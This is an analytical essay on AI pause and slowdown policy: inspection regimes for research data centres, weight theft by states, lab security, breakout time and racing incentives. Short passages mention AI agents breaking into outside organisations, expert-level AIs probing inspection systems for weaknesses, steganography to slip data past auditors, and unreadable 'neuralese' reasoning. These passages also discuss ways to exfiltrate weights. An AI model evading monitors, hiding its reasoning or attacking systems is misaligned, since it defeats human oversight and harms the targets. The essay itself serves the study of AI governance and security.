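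Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines a merger under the US government without recommending one. She proposes that both technical staff and leaders be able to call an emergency pause, and that the project plan in advance for how to respond if its weights are stolen. Government control could give developers the help that RAND thinks they may need against state attackers. But she warns that a project without enough caution and security could harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

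A merged project would probably have a better model than any of its members had alone, since it would combine their chips and methods. Its staff could also learn secrets that now stay in separate companies, so one disloyal employee could give away more. It might not pause at all. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a government would most likely start such a project to reach AGI before its adversaries. A pooled facility could protect the most dangerous weights almost as well as a merged project would, and companies could use it without first merging their staff and research.

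## Inspection and secrecy in an international slowdown

Even if every American company slowed down, the United States and China would each want proof that the other country was slowing down too. But an inspector who can tell what a rival's chips are doing may also learn how the rival builds its models, and this risk grows as inspections become more thorough.

In *Research Note*, Cankaya describes the same conflict inside a single data centre. The operator wants to protect confidential data, and the inspector wants to be sure the operator is not cheating.

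Governments can use satellites to spot large data centres by their buildings and heat, and unusual power use can point to hidden ones. These outside checks don't reveal how a lab trains its models, but a data centre that is training a new model can look much like one that is answering customers' questions. Inspectors have to go inside to tell them apart, and the country that is ahead has more to lose from letting inspectors in.

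### Four regimes for AI research

The most detailed attempt to address this conflict is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040. It recommends Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centres that both can inspect. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, listed research transparency as the plan's second principle, after buying time.

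The plan separates research data centres, which train models and run experiments, from inference data centres, which only run models that the two governments have approved. A supplement to the plan compares four regimes for the research centres. All four are meant to let each government check the other without trusting it, keep model weights safe from states, and let the public keep using frontier models.

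| Regime | Who may enter or take part | What may leave | New training | Methods leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Company researchers, auditors from both countries, and anyone who buys computing time | Almost everything except weights and some data, at a limited rate | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors, who may come and go | Reports that both governments approve, and whatever people remember | Yes | About 47% |
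| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors, who must stay on site | No research information | Yes | About 14% |
| Ban on compute-intensive AI research | Inspectors who check declared chips but not the data on them | No new methods, because large-scale research stops | No | No estimate |

In the first three regimes, weights may also travel from research centres to inference centres, because otherwise nobody could use the new models.

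Total research transparency would let a Chinese academic test a half-trained American model, or ask an AI to search an American company's logs for banned experiments. Nobody, including the company's own staff, could view the weights directly. A company that wanted to cheat would have to guess what thousands of outsiders might look for in its logs, whereas under the next two regimes it would only have to fool a small team of auditors.

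Filtered transparency keeps research inside a guarded boundary, but researchers still leave with what they know, and the project expects most leaks to happen this way. Governments could adjust how much of each report they redact, but that would not stop researchers from sharing what they remember.

Algorithmic security blocks this route by confining everyone, including the auditors. The auditors could not send out detailed reports either, because someone could hide stolen data in an innocent-looking document (steganography). Each government would have to accept its auditors' conclusions without seeing the evidence. This regime protects methods best, but it gives outsiders the least reason to believe that the other side is complying.

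A ban needs much less intrusive inspection. Without reading any code, inspectors would confirm where the chips are and that nobody is using them for large-scale research. In the scenario, the world does this for about six months in 2029.

### Why the plan guards weights and publishes methods

The project recommends total research transparency. It argues that protecting methods to SL5 would be extremely difficult, since people can memorize them. Model weights are easier to guard and more useful to a thief. Someone who reads a published method still needs chips to train a model, and inspectors would be monitoring almost all chips under the deal.

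Publishing methods would also help the US and Chinese governments judge whether a new kind of model was safe enough to train. If its design were secret, the only experts who understood it would work for the companies that wanted to build it.

The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR, describes how secrecy hampered METR's assessment of risks at several AI companies. METR had to justify each question in advance, and company lawyers and press staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the material. One employee who tested a company's defences from inside spent three weeks keeping his findings from his own manager. When METR could talk to more people, they raised many points that the small group had missed.

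The project also expects publication to weaken the race between companies, because a company gains less from a discovery it has to share at once. For example, companies may now work on "neuralese", model reasoning in a form that people cannot read, for fear that a competitor will develop it first. If all research were public, they could see that no competitor was working on it.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that this effect would be strong. A company could still profit from being first, and many researchers like to publish because it earns them credit. According to one reader, a member of the project conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in discovering methods would have to come from regulation.

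*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the better decisions that open scrutiny produces might be worth giving up several years of slowdown. The trade is worthwhile only if governments act on what outsiders find. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes about what to ban. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a worrying discovery, and the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout until they agree to ban it. The project replied that even this would be a significant improvement on the present and that it would welcome a better procedure.

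### How the limit on outgoing data works

Each research centre would divide its information between two internal databases. One would hold the weights and some training data and settings, and no person could read it directly. The other would hold code, prompts, the models' written reasoning and most other records.

Anyone could ask for material from the second database, but all outgoing information would share a connection of about one megabyte a second. Users would bid for space on it in a continuous auction, and a copy of everything they took out would go into a free public database. This is fast enough for papers and code but slow for weights:

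time to copy a model = size of the model / rate of transfer

At one megabyte per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 11.6 days, and copying a five-terabyte model would take 58 days. A thief who compressed the one-terabyte model to a quarter of its size, losing some quality, could finish in about three days.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed to the plan, claims that stealing the weights over the network would take decades. That is inconsistent with a limit of one megabyte a second, which would let about 315 terabytes out in a decade. The claim would be closer to the truth if the thief could use only 1% of the connection, since copying one terabyte would then take just over three years.

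The limit therefore delays a theft and makes it easier to notice, but does not rule it out. Twelve days is very little in a ten-year slowdown. The thief would have to outbid other users for most of the connection, which should attract attention, and investigators would have a record in the public copy. But if the thief disguised the weights well, investigators might not recognise them until the transfer was complete.

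The limit also covers only one route out. The link from research centres to inference centres must be fast because whole models travel along it, so a thief would probably try that link first. Inference centres would accept any request but release only verified outputs from approved models. Guards would search people for storage devices as they left.

### How much secrecy each regime would keep

The project calls its leakage figures very rough guesses. Its members say they are not security experts and would like security experts to make their own forecasts. The figures also lack a time period, which matters because a method that leaks after five years is much less useful to a rival than one that leaks in a week.

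Even so, the estimates help explain the recommendation. Filtered transparency gives up most of the public scrutiny but reduces leaks only from 67% to 47%. Confining the researchers produces the larger drop, to 14%, but many of them would probably refuse to go.

Even under total research transparency, about a third of methods would stay private, such as those that depend on huge collections of training tasks or on particular chips. The plan would steer companies towards research into these methods. It would also have them improve their models mainly by using more computing power, so that they discover fewer methods.

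Suppose companies would normally discover 100 useful methods a year. About 67 would leak under total research transparency, 47 under filtered transparency, and 14 under algorithmic security. If regulation halved the number of discoveries, only about 34 would leak under total research transparency. Regulation would have to prevent almost four-fifths of discoveries to reduce that number to 14. These counts treat all methods as equally valuable, although a single new architecture could matter more than dozens of small improvements.

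### Whether published methods would feed covert projects

The main objection is that a covert project could use everything the open projects published and put all its own effort into going further. The project accepts that methods will probably leak to covert projects but considers bad regulation the greater danger.

This judgement depends on covert projects being slow. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan's forecasters expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips from sales records and the size of the data centres that house most of them. They estimate that a country using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

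One reader asked why the covert project would take so long, since the scenario's slowdown begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. The AI Futures Project answered that the covert project would have too few chips. It assumes the project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, out of about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. Roughly half of those 200 million would be doing AI research, so the covert project would have about a two-hundredth of the computing power that open research had before the slowdown.

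If progress were strictly proportional to chips, a year's work would take the covert project 200 years. The forecast is far shorter, so it must assume that other things, such as better methods, can partly make up for missing chips. If they can do so more easily than assumed, the covert project could finish years earlier than forecast.

Readers raised several ways this could happen. Someone might publish a method so efficient that a dangerous model could run on modest hardware, which would make control of large data centres much less useful. People could also apply new methods to open-weight models they had already downloaded. Nobody can withdraw a published method, so the two governments could not easily correct the policy if it proved to be a mistake.

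One reader wanted to restrict AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, and to place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another pointed out that both governments would then learn of any very efficient method, and each could use it secretly. The AI Futures Project said that limits on what researchers may discuss would probably harm the public's ability to judge the risks, but that it was open to stricter rules if governments wanted them and could limit this harm.

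Inspectors might also miss research inside the monitored data centres. Another reader said the transparency plan concedes in a footnote that a cheat could hide research in traffic the monitors see. The reader wanted the project to measure how much information could pass this way, just as it measures the share of chips that inspectors can account for.

The project hopes that detection will improve during the slowdown. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* recommends faster development of lie detectors and of AI auditors that can check private records without revealing them. In the scenario, these tools make governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. They would be most useful in the early 2030s, but no one can count on having them by then.

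### The later years of the plan

In the early 2030s, the two countries let companies build stronger models, up to a limit that rises at the same rate for both. In the mid-2030s, they pause development when models are about as capable as the best human experts. They use those models to work on alignment, and in about 2040 they hand some powers of government to AI systems, if they are certain by then that the systems are safe.

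Weight security becomes more important as the ceiling rises. The project does not think a leak of weaker models would necessarily be fatal, but says protecting the weights will probably be essential once models match top experts. A covert effort that stole such a model would not need to train one with its few chips.

Each country would deter the other from breaking the deal by keeping the ability to destroy the other's data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that this might not work if detecting a violation took several days. An intelligence explosion might be over by then, or the cheating country might move its model weights and newest methods elsewhere just before the attack, which would give it a large head start when both sides rebuilt. A government determined to break the deal could also ignore the limit on outgoing data and drive the storage devices off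 the site.

Forethought adds that a cheater might use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the inspection system. It proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse to do this, but a country with its own copy of the weights could probably remove that restriction.

The United States would also give up much of its lead. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether the whole lead would be gone after the pause. The project said no, because better tools would have ruled out covert projects by 2040. The reader objected that openly run laboratories would still catch up, and dozens of them around the world might be able to build superintelligence if the deal collapsed. Elsewhere the project treats this catching up as a benefit because it would prevent any single company or country from dominating the rest.

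American officials may not agree to total research transparency. Planned Obsolescence supports it but says it would wipe out very valuable company secrets and a large part of the American lead, and expects a weaker system that relies on outside auditors. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts China would want the deal either. China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other technologies, and may not believe that being eight months behind in AI will ruin it. The project answered that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

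### Inspecting chips without reading everything

Engineers are trying to reduce what inspectors have to see. One tool is the network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable without interrupting it. Cankaya estimates that optical taps inside a data centre would add about 0.2–1.5% to its cost.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how inspectors could use the copies. The operator commits itself to a record of what its chips did before it knows which parts the inspectors will choose. The inspectors pick some at random and check them in a room with no outside connection, so that the data cannot leave. If an operator had falsified 1% of its records, a check of 300 random ones would have a 95% chance of finding at least one:

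1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, might later replace the closed room. Neither method helps with chips the operator never declared.

Taps can also compromise customers' privacy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that governments could read almost everything people ask AI systems, at a time when most businesses and political campaigns depend on them. The plan would allow services that keep no record of users' requests, but would limit them to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide. The project replied that the plan would still work if these services had a much larger share of computing power.

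Inspectors would learn much less if they only measured how fast data moved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers favour a halt to AI development, studies this approach in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a model that answers questions mostly sends out text. A slow connection can therefore prevent training but still allow a model to answer questions.

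*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing the cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with ones 4,000 times slower that carry perhaps 100 megabytes a second. An inspector could check the cables without seeing any code, weights or customer data. But slower cables would not stop a company from running small experiments within a rack or using its existing models to look for better methods.

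### Halts that rely on control of chips

The fourth regime resembles what MIRI has proposed. It avoids the main conflict between inspection and secrecy because inspectors count and locate chips instead of studying research. Chips suit this kind of control because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced ones. ASML builds about 60 of these machines a year, at $200–400 million each.

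Some supporters of a halt would go further and dismantle the industry. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed destroying many existing AI chips, the factories that make them and ASML's machines, and splitting up the teams that know how to build them. The reader guessed that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate again if the agreement failed. Another reader cited a draft treaty, published with a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that would restrict chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology.

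The project thought dismantling the industry might be at least as good as Plan A, but worried about hidden chips. A covert project with 100,000 chips would be small in a world full of AI data centres, but could be far ahead in a world with almost none. It might also improve its methods ten- or a hundredfold over a decade. The first reader replied that spies would probably discover it and that most of its chips would wear out after about five years.

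Secrecy matters less under these halts than in a race, but someone could still undermine them by hiding a copy of an existing frontier model and improving it with a few hidden chips, or by secretly keeping the knowledge needed to rebuild the chip industry. China has reportedly built a prototype of ASML's most advanced type of machine with the help of former ASML engineers, and aims to make working chips with it by 2028.

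### Keeping dangerous AI years away

A proposal written shortly before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi would use breakout time to decide how strict a halt should be. In AI, breakout time would be how long a skilled and well-funded group would need to get from permitted models to dangerous ones. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the same idea and was designed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb.

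The proposal aims for a breakout time of two to three years. Forecasts of AI progress are unreliable, and this margin is meant to keep the true figure at one year or more even if the estimate is badly wrong. Governments could lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips or by making companies delete their strongest models. They could also tighten the limits later, for example if someone published a more efficient training method.

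The author thinks that AI systems could improve themselves without human help within one or two years at the present pace. Open-weight models are about six to eight months behind the best closed ones, so deleting the closed ones would extend that to between 18 and 32 months. That might fall short of the target, so the halt would probably need limits on chips as well. The author would delete at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and the newest Anthropic models.

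Deletion works only if no copy survives, and nobody can delete what researchers remember. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

breakout time = work remaining, in months at the present pace / speed relative to that pace

In a hypothetical example, permitted models are 18 months short of the dangerous level, and chip limits hold a covert group to half the present pace. The group might have a hidden copy of a deleted model that was six months more advanced, or a leaked method that lets it work 50% faster.

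| What the covert group has | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| Neither | 36 months |
| The deleted model | 24 months |
| The leaked method | 24 months |
| Both | 16 months |

Either leak would use up the whole margin above the two-year minimum, and both together would breach the minimum. Governments could respond to a published method by allowing fewer chips, but they could not respond to a stolen model they did not know about, which a thief might have copied years before the halt began.

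## The case that no pause can be secured

Governments cannot delete a copy they do not know about, and some security specialists think no developer can stop a determined state from making one. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, half-jokingly calls them "security doomers" in his 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He defines a security doomer as someone who believes either that sophisticated state attackers can steal any AI system, or that stopping them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. If either belief is right, a leader that pauses cannot rely on keeping its lead, however well it prepares.

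Other opponents of a pause do not need theft for their argument. They expect rivals to build the same systems themselves.

### Rivals that would build the systems anyway

*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that controls move AI capability elsewhere instead of stopping it. Within a year of tighter American chip controls, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing the kind of chip they were meant to block. The Washington Free Beacon opinion piece *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that it is already too late for a pause because anyone can build hacking tools on open-weight models. Its claim that Chinese hackers have used such a tool against Taiwanese government websites is unverified.

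These arguments would apply even if a company's security were perfect. They are strongest against a long pause by one country, since China might need only about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. For the milder slowdowns it examined, ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would not necessarily need a deal with China to regulate its own companies.

The arguments also do not apply directly to a pause that both countries join. In the imaginary debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing a mutual pause while an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral one. To rebut the mutual proposal, the opponent has to show that China would refuse to join or would cheat.

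### Whether anyone can keep out the best attackers

The theft-based case begins with attacks that states have already carried out. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo describes the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019. The attackers installed backdoors at 18,000 organisations, then chose more than 200 of them for further attack, including Microsoft, the Pentagon, NATO and the cybersecurity firm FireEye. Brundage adds that Chinese hackers stole millions of applications for American security clearances, and that Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's heavily protected uranium plant at Natanz.

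*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) applies this record to AI companies. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, former special forces operators and researchers at leading labs. They concluded that the Chinese government had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

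One former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws at the company. The first could give someone access to its most valuable weights, and the second would have let any employee copy weights out unnoticed. He said that staff had reported both but that the company left them open for months.

Hardware may be harder to fix. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server and keep running when it is switched off. An attacker who controls one has privileged access to the server. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence was to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the parts.

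An online exchange about AI that speeds up research tenfold produced an even more pessimistic view. One participant wanted enough security that a top-priority Chinese operation to steal the weights would have an 80–90% chance of failing over two years. A second, who had worked in formal security, doubted that any measures could protect a file in use that well. He thought RAND's list for SL5 left out many standard spying techniques, but he did not name them. The only reliable protection he could suggest was not creating the model.

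Most of this evidence shows that lab security is weak, not that securing a pause is impossible. If the researcher's account is right, OpenAI could have fixed both flaws but was slow to do so. SolarWinds shows that leading states can enter well-defended networks, including those of security firms, but not that they could then copy several terabytes out of an isolated system built to stop large transfers. The insiders' claim about regular thefts would matter more, but the insiders are unnamed, and no one has publicly confirmed such a theft.

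The hardware problem comes closer to being unsolvable, at least for the next few years. Harris and Harris expect that moving the supply chains will take years, and several teams told them that existing data centres probably could not be converted to the necessary standard. A company that wants to pause in 2027 therefore has to use some parts it cannot fully trust. However, even with a compromised part in place, a thief still has to get the weights out of the building.

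The standard in the online exchange is also less demanding than it sounds. If the theft rate is constant, an 80–90% chance of avoiding theft for two years means a 5–11% chance of theft in one year, roughly what the earlier calculation required for a year-long pause. Whether a developer can meet that standard is still an open question, because no one has published a realistic test.

### Whether strong security would halt the company

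Brundage takes seriously the sceptics' argument about the burden of security, and concedes that extreme measures could destroy the advantage they were meant to protect. A measure that slowed research by half, or drove researchers to a competitor, would be untenable for a company only a few months ahead.

Other sceptics expect strong security to be even more disruptive. One argued in an online discussion that keeping model weights only on servers that could withstand an attack by a state would halt a company's frontier training for months, if not years. The former security worker thought the necessary measures would practically shut a company down and leave the field to less careful competitors. In his experience, organisations that asked for very high security refused to do what it required, then adopted a much weaker substitute and treated it as equivalent.

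This objection is much weaker during a pause, because a developer that has already stopped training loses nothing if new security measures prevent it. The developer could use the pause for months of rebuilding that would be ruinous in a race. It would still be vulnerable until it finished, so it would need to do as much as possible before the pause.

*Implications of the AI security gap* warns that state-proof security would slow safety research a lot, as well as capability research. Suppose that it halves the speed of safety research but prevents theft completely. A 12-month pause would then produce six months' worth of safety work at the normal rate. Without the extra security, the developer works at full speed until a theft ends the pause. By the earlier formula, it averages less than six months of work only if the theft rate is above about 0.13 a month, so the strict security is worthwhile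 only above that rate. Sceptics who think theft is almost certain must assume a higher rate, so on their own view the developer should accept security that works even if it slows safety research a lot.

### Whether leaked methods are enough

A developer that protects its weights might still let its methods leak. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could let a rival train frontier models ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Harris and Harris think Americans should assume that China already knows every algorithmic secret in American labs.

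A tenfold gain would matter a great deal. It would have the same effect as ten times as many chips, reducing the American advantage in computing power from 16 to 1.6. In the formula based on IFP's figures, the lead without distillation would fall from 13 months to:

3.25 × log₂(1.6) ≈ 2.2 months

Yet Chinese models were still about six or seven months behind in 2026. Whether China lacked the secrets or the chips to use them, leaked methods have so far not erased the lead.

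The leader's extra chips protect it less during a pause, so a rival that learned a tenfold improvement in the first month could catch up in much less than a year. Leaked methods are therefore a reason to shorten a pause or to start it with a larger lead. They would make a pause useless only if the rival could use them almost immediately.

### Whether one success is enough

A defender has to keep the weights safe for the whole pause, because a single complete theft is enough for an attacker. But most attacks have several stages, and the defender can stop the theft at any of them. A thief may have to enter the network, reach the systems that hold the weights, get permission to read them, move terabytes of data past the monitors and avoid discovery until the transfer is complete.

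Suppose an attack has five stages and the thief makes two serious attempts a month. If the stages and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − (1 − s⁵)ⁿ

Here s is the chance of getting through each stage and n is the number of attempts.

| Chance of passing each stage | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Theft within one year | Theft within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
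| 50% | 3.1% | 53% | 98% |
| 30% | 0.24% | 6% | 25% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 0.8% | 4% |

Moderate improvements at every stage can therefore make a large difference. The sceptics' argument is much stronger for a five-year pause than for a one-year pause. It is also stronger if the stages are not independent. An employee with access to the weights can skip the first three, and a compromised supplier may let an attacker bypass several. Attackers also learn from their failures, although a failed attempt can alert the defender.

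Harris and Harris add that an attacker could wreck a secure data centre and then steal the model from the less secure site where the developer resumed its work. One former special forces operator estimated that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data centre worth about $2 billion, and the centre's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris therefore argue that nobody in a race can protect weights from theft without also protecting the building from destruction.

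They make an exception for countries that are not racing. Such a country can lose its data centre and still keep the model, because storing a copy of the weights securely is relatively easy. So can a developer that has paused, as long as it is willing to suspend its safety research until the data centre is working again.

### Brundage's case for guarding weights

Brundage accepts much of the sceptics' evidence but thinks they set the wrong goal by expecting a company to protect every system and secret from every attacker. He would give up on protecting most algorithmic secrets and put the largest shared effort into securing the weights of the few models that most need it.

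Because weights are so large and hardly anyone needs to handle them directly, he thinks a data centre could let people use a model while making it very hard to move the model itself. In Brundage's sketch:

- Several parties have to approve any transfer of weights out of the data centre.
- Equipment at both ends of each cable allows only approved kinds of requests and answers, up to a daily limit, and anything unusual prompts an investigation.
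- Guards protect the building, nobody approaches the chips alone, and the chips themselves resist attempts to read the weights.
- Well-funded teams repeatedly try to break in.

The company could limit the inconvenience by making these controls stricter only for more sensitive models. Brundage also wants governments and companies to share the costs. They could fund better confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip processes it, and publish secure software that any developer could use to give its staff access to a model.

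He gives two examples of security that has worked. Governments have spent billions of dollars keeping nuclear weapons safe from thieves and ready to use. Companies also protect the private keys that secure email and online shopping, even though billions of people depend on them and a stolen key could be worth billions of dollars.

Neither example is a close match. A private key can stay inside one small sealed device that performs a simple calculation, but a frontier model runs on many chips and answers almost any question. Others can then train their own models to imitate those answers. The owner of a stolen bomb would also notice that it was missing, but the owner of a copied model might not notice the theft, because the original stays in place.

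The nuclear example does support Brundage's distinction between weights and methods. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* counts the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, among the failed attempts to secure a complex system. Spies took its designs, but nobody stole a finished bomb, so the Soviet Union still had to build its own, which it tested in 1949.

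Brundage hopes to make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it. This aim is sensible in ordinary competition but harder to meet during a pause. The sabotage program Stuxnet reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and Brundage expected training runs to cost more than that before long. As training becomes more expensive, a state has reason to spend more on theft. During a pause, a successful theft on the first day could also save China the year it would otherwise need to catch up.

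He also admits that confidential computing in 2025 did not work for full-sized models and that nobody had tested it enough against serious attackers. He had seen no argument that weight security was impossible, but nobody had built it. His essay refutes the claim that security is hopeless in principle but leaves open whether developers can have it ready before they need to pause.

### Whether delaying theft is enough

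An inevitable theft might still come too late to spoil a pause. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that a company's level of security matters even if the best attackers could defeat it.

For example, suppose a state has an even chance of stealing a model within three months. If the theft rate is constant, a 12-month pause has only a 6% chance of ending without a theft. If better security extends the time needed for an even chance to 18 months, the figure rises to 63%. The attacker will almost certainly succeed in both cases if it keeps trying for ten years, but better security gives the developer a reasonable chance of finishing its pause first.

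Delaying theft is enough when the developer mainly wants to stay ahead. The developer can use the time for safety work and then build a stronger model, which makes the stolen one less valuable. This only works if the developer resumes with some of its lead left, so delay helps less when the pause uses up the whole lead.

Delay helps less if the model is dangerous enough to cause a disaster on its own. Nevo points out that someone could still use a stolen model to do something terrible even if the company had a better one a few months later. The developer then has to keep the model secure until society has defences against whatever it can do, which might take much longer than the pause.

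### AI that finds and fixes flaws

These estimates assume that attackers and defenders do not change much, but AI is improving quickly at finding flaws in software. According to Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*, defenders might find and fix every flaw before an attacker could use it, or the side with the best model might be able to hack anyone who defended with a weaker one.

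A frontier developer starts with an advantage because it can examine its own code with a model nobody else has, while outside attackers may have neither the code nor the model. OpenAI's agents, for example, found flaws in the company's defences during the September pause. The developer will already have fixed many of the flaws that an attacker could find with a weaker model.

A large number of fixes, such as the 18,000 that Anthropic reported, does not show that a system is safe. Suppose a system has 1,000 exploitable flaws and the developer fixes 99% of them, leaving ten. If an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each one, it has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one. Fixing 99.9% of the flaws would leave only one and reduce the attacker's chance to 50%. An attacker would usually need several flaws to reach the weights and copy them out, so the real risk of theft could be lower.

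The defender's advantage may also shrink during a pause, because its best model stops improving while rivals' models keep getting better. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said in 2026 that its model GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. CyberGym tests whether a model can review code, find security flaws and confirm that they are real. Nobody has independently verified the result, and Noahpinion notes that this is only one measure of cyber skill. But GLM-5.3 is open-source, so anyone trying to break into an American lab can use it.

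A pause also helps a company defend itself. The company adds less new software and equipment, so the flaws it fixes are more likely to stay fixed. It can also use the computing power freed from training to search the same code repeatedly for flaws. Its defences could therefore keep improving for some time after its best model stopped improving.

Other events of 2026 are less encouraging. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests. Those targets were probably easier to enter than a specially protected store of weights. But AI companies depend on many outside suppliers, and one that fixes flaws slowly could let an attacker in even if the company's own code were excellent. Better code would also do little against bribed employees or hardware tampered with before delivery.

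AI therefore seems likely to help a well-prepared developer defend at least its own software during the first months of a pause. The advantage is less certain later, when attackers may have equally good models. The evidence is still thin, because it consists mainly of company reports, one unverified test result and attacks on organisations other than frontier labs.

### What sceptics recommend

People who doubt that anyone can prevent theft recommend very different policies. Each recommendation depends on at least one assumption unrelated to security.

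The claim that theft is unavoidable does not by itself justify refusing to pause, because racing would give thieves better models to steal. Racing is the better choice only if a thief could improve the stolen model fast enough to overtake a paused leader, which depends on the thief's chips and researchers.

Harris and Harris say the United States should slow China down and protect its own labs before moving towards superintelligence. They accept that no defence is perfect, and want security good enough to identify attackers, along with active operations against foreign spies and rival AI projects. They also want any national project to be able to halt development if it discovers a serious breach. They treat a theft as a possible reason to stop, since the thief might also get whatever the project built next, whereas the usual argument is that a theft forces a pausing leader to start racing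 again.

Some people would pause only under a treaty. If theft is certain, a treaty is more attractive, because a country that cannot protect its lead gives up less by signing. But that does not show that a treaty would work. Harris and Harris report that none of the national security professionals they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and say that cooperation would require verification technology that is still years away. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China likes the idea of AI arms control because it intends to cheat.

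These objections are in some tension with the argument about theft. If leading states can steal almost anything from an AI lab, American spies should have a good chance of discovering a secret Chinese project. China might protect its secrets better than American companies do, but that would mean strong security is possible. A sceptic could avoid the contradiction by arguing that open societies are much easier to spy on, though this is a narrower claim than saying no lab can be secure.

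A third option is to publish methods instead of trying to hide them, as the AI Futures Project recommends for an international slowdown. The risk of leaks does not justify this on its own, because a method that one rival steals is still unavailable to everyone else, and a rival that learns it late has less time to use it. Publication makes sense if the benefits of outside scrutiny outweigh the harm of giving covert projects the same information.

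The last option is to stop before anyone builds a model worth stealing. *We need a hardware moratorium now* gives the danger of weight theft as one reason to halt AI hardware. The former security worker's advice not to create the target also favours this option. It follows most directly from the sceptics' premises, since no one can steal a model that does not exist. But stopping this early conflicts with the Plan C roadmap's advice to pause late, when models can do more safety research but would be more dangerous if stolen.

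Even this option protects only against theft. If one company stopped early, its rivals could still build the dangerous model themselves, and the company would have given up its chance to study a similar one first. To prevent that, the other leading developers would have to stop too, which brings back the problem of getting China to agree and checking that it complies.

The former security worker preferred to prepare for the aftermath of a theft, but he doubted that companies would do so, because they would have to admit that their defences would probably fail. Harris and Harris suggest that the United States prepare by keeping far more computing power for running models than its rivals have, so that it could get better results from the same weights than a thief could. This would be useful whether or not theft is inevitable, and a developer could combine it with better security and a short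 pause.

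## Whether better security leads developers to slow down or to race

If a developer protects its best model from every serious thief, it has months in which it could stop for safety work while its rivals stay behind. But nothing obliges it to, and it could instead use those months to get further ahead or to build superintelligence before anyone else does.

### Why a secure leader might keep going

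In a mathematical model from RAND, the decision to speed up AGI development is a trade-off between the perceived benefits of getting there first and the perceived risks. Better security mostly affects the perceived benefits. It doesn't give anyone a new reason to worry about misaligned AI, so a leader that thought the danger was small before securing its models will probably still think so afterwards.

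Better security would answer the objection that theft could cut a pause short, but it would not persuade Sacks, who wants to keep every month of the American lead. It would also not slow an American competitor that is two months behind and catching up through its own work. A developer that takes the danger seriously may give up some of its lead even with imperfect security, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model by at least six weeks.

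### The argument that security encourages racing

Better security gives rival countries more reason to race to superintelligence, because it makes the winner's model harder to steal. If the loser could soon steal it, the winner would not be the only country with superintelligence for long, so both countries would have less to gain from winning and less to fear from losing.

The earlier formula for the length of a usable pause shows how large this effect could be, because it also gives the average time a winner would have its model to itself. With a 12-month lead, that time is 3.2 months at a monthly theft rate of 0.30 and 10.7 months at a rate of 0.02. The same improvement in security therefore more than triples both the pause a leader could take and the period of sole control it could win. Whether it encourages racing depends on how much difference racing makes:

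gain from racing = increase in the chance of winning × months of sole control

The increases in this table are invented.

| Situation | Increase in the chance of winning | Months of sole control | Gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security, close race | 40 points | 3.2 | 1.3 months |
| Strong security, close race | 40 points | 10.7 | 4.3 months |
| Strong security, comfortable lead | 10 points | 10.7 | 1.1 months |

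Strong security reduces the leader's incentive to race only if the leader is so far ahead that racing adds less than about 12 percentage points to its chance of winning. Even then, the rival may work harder to build its own model because it can no longer count on stealing the winner's.

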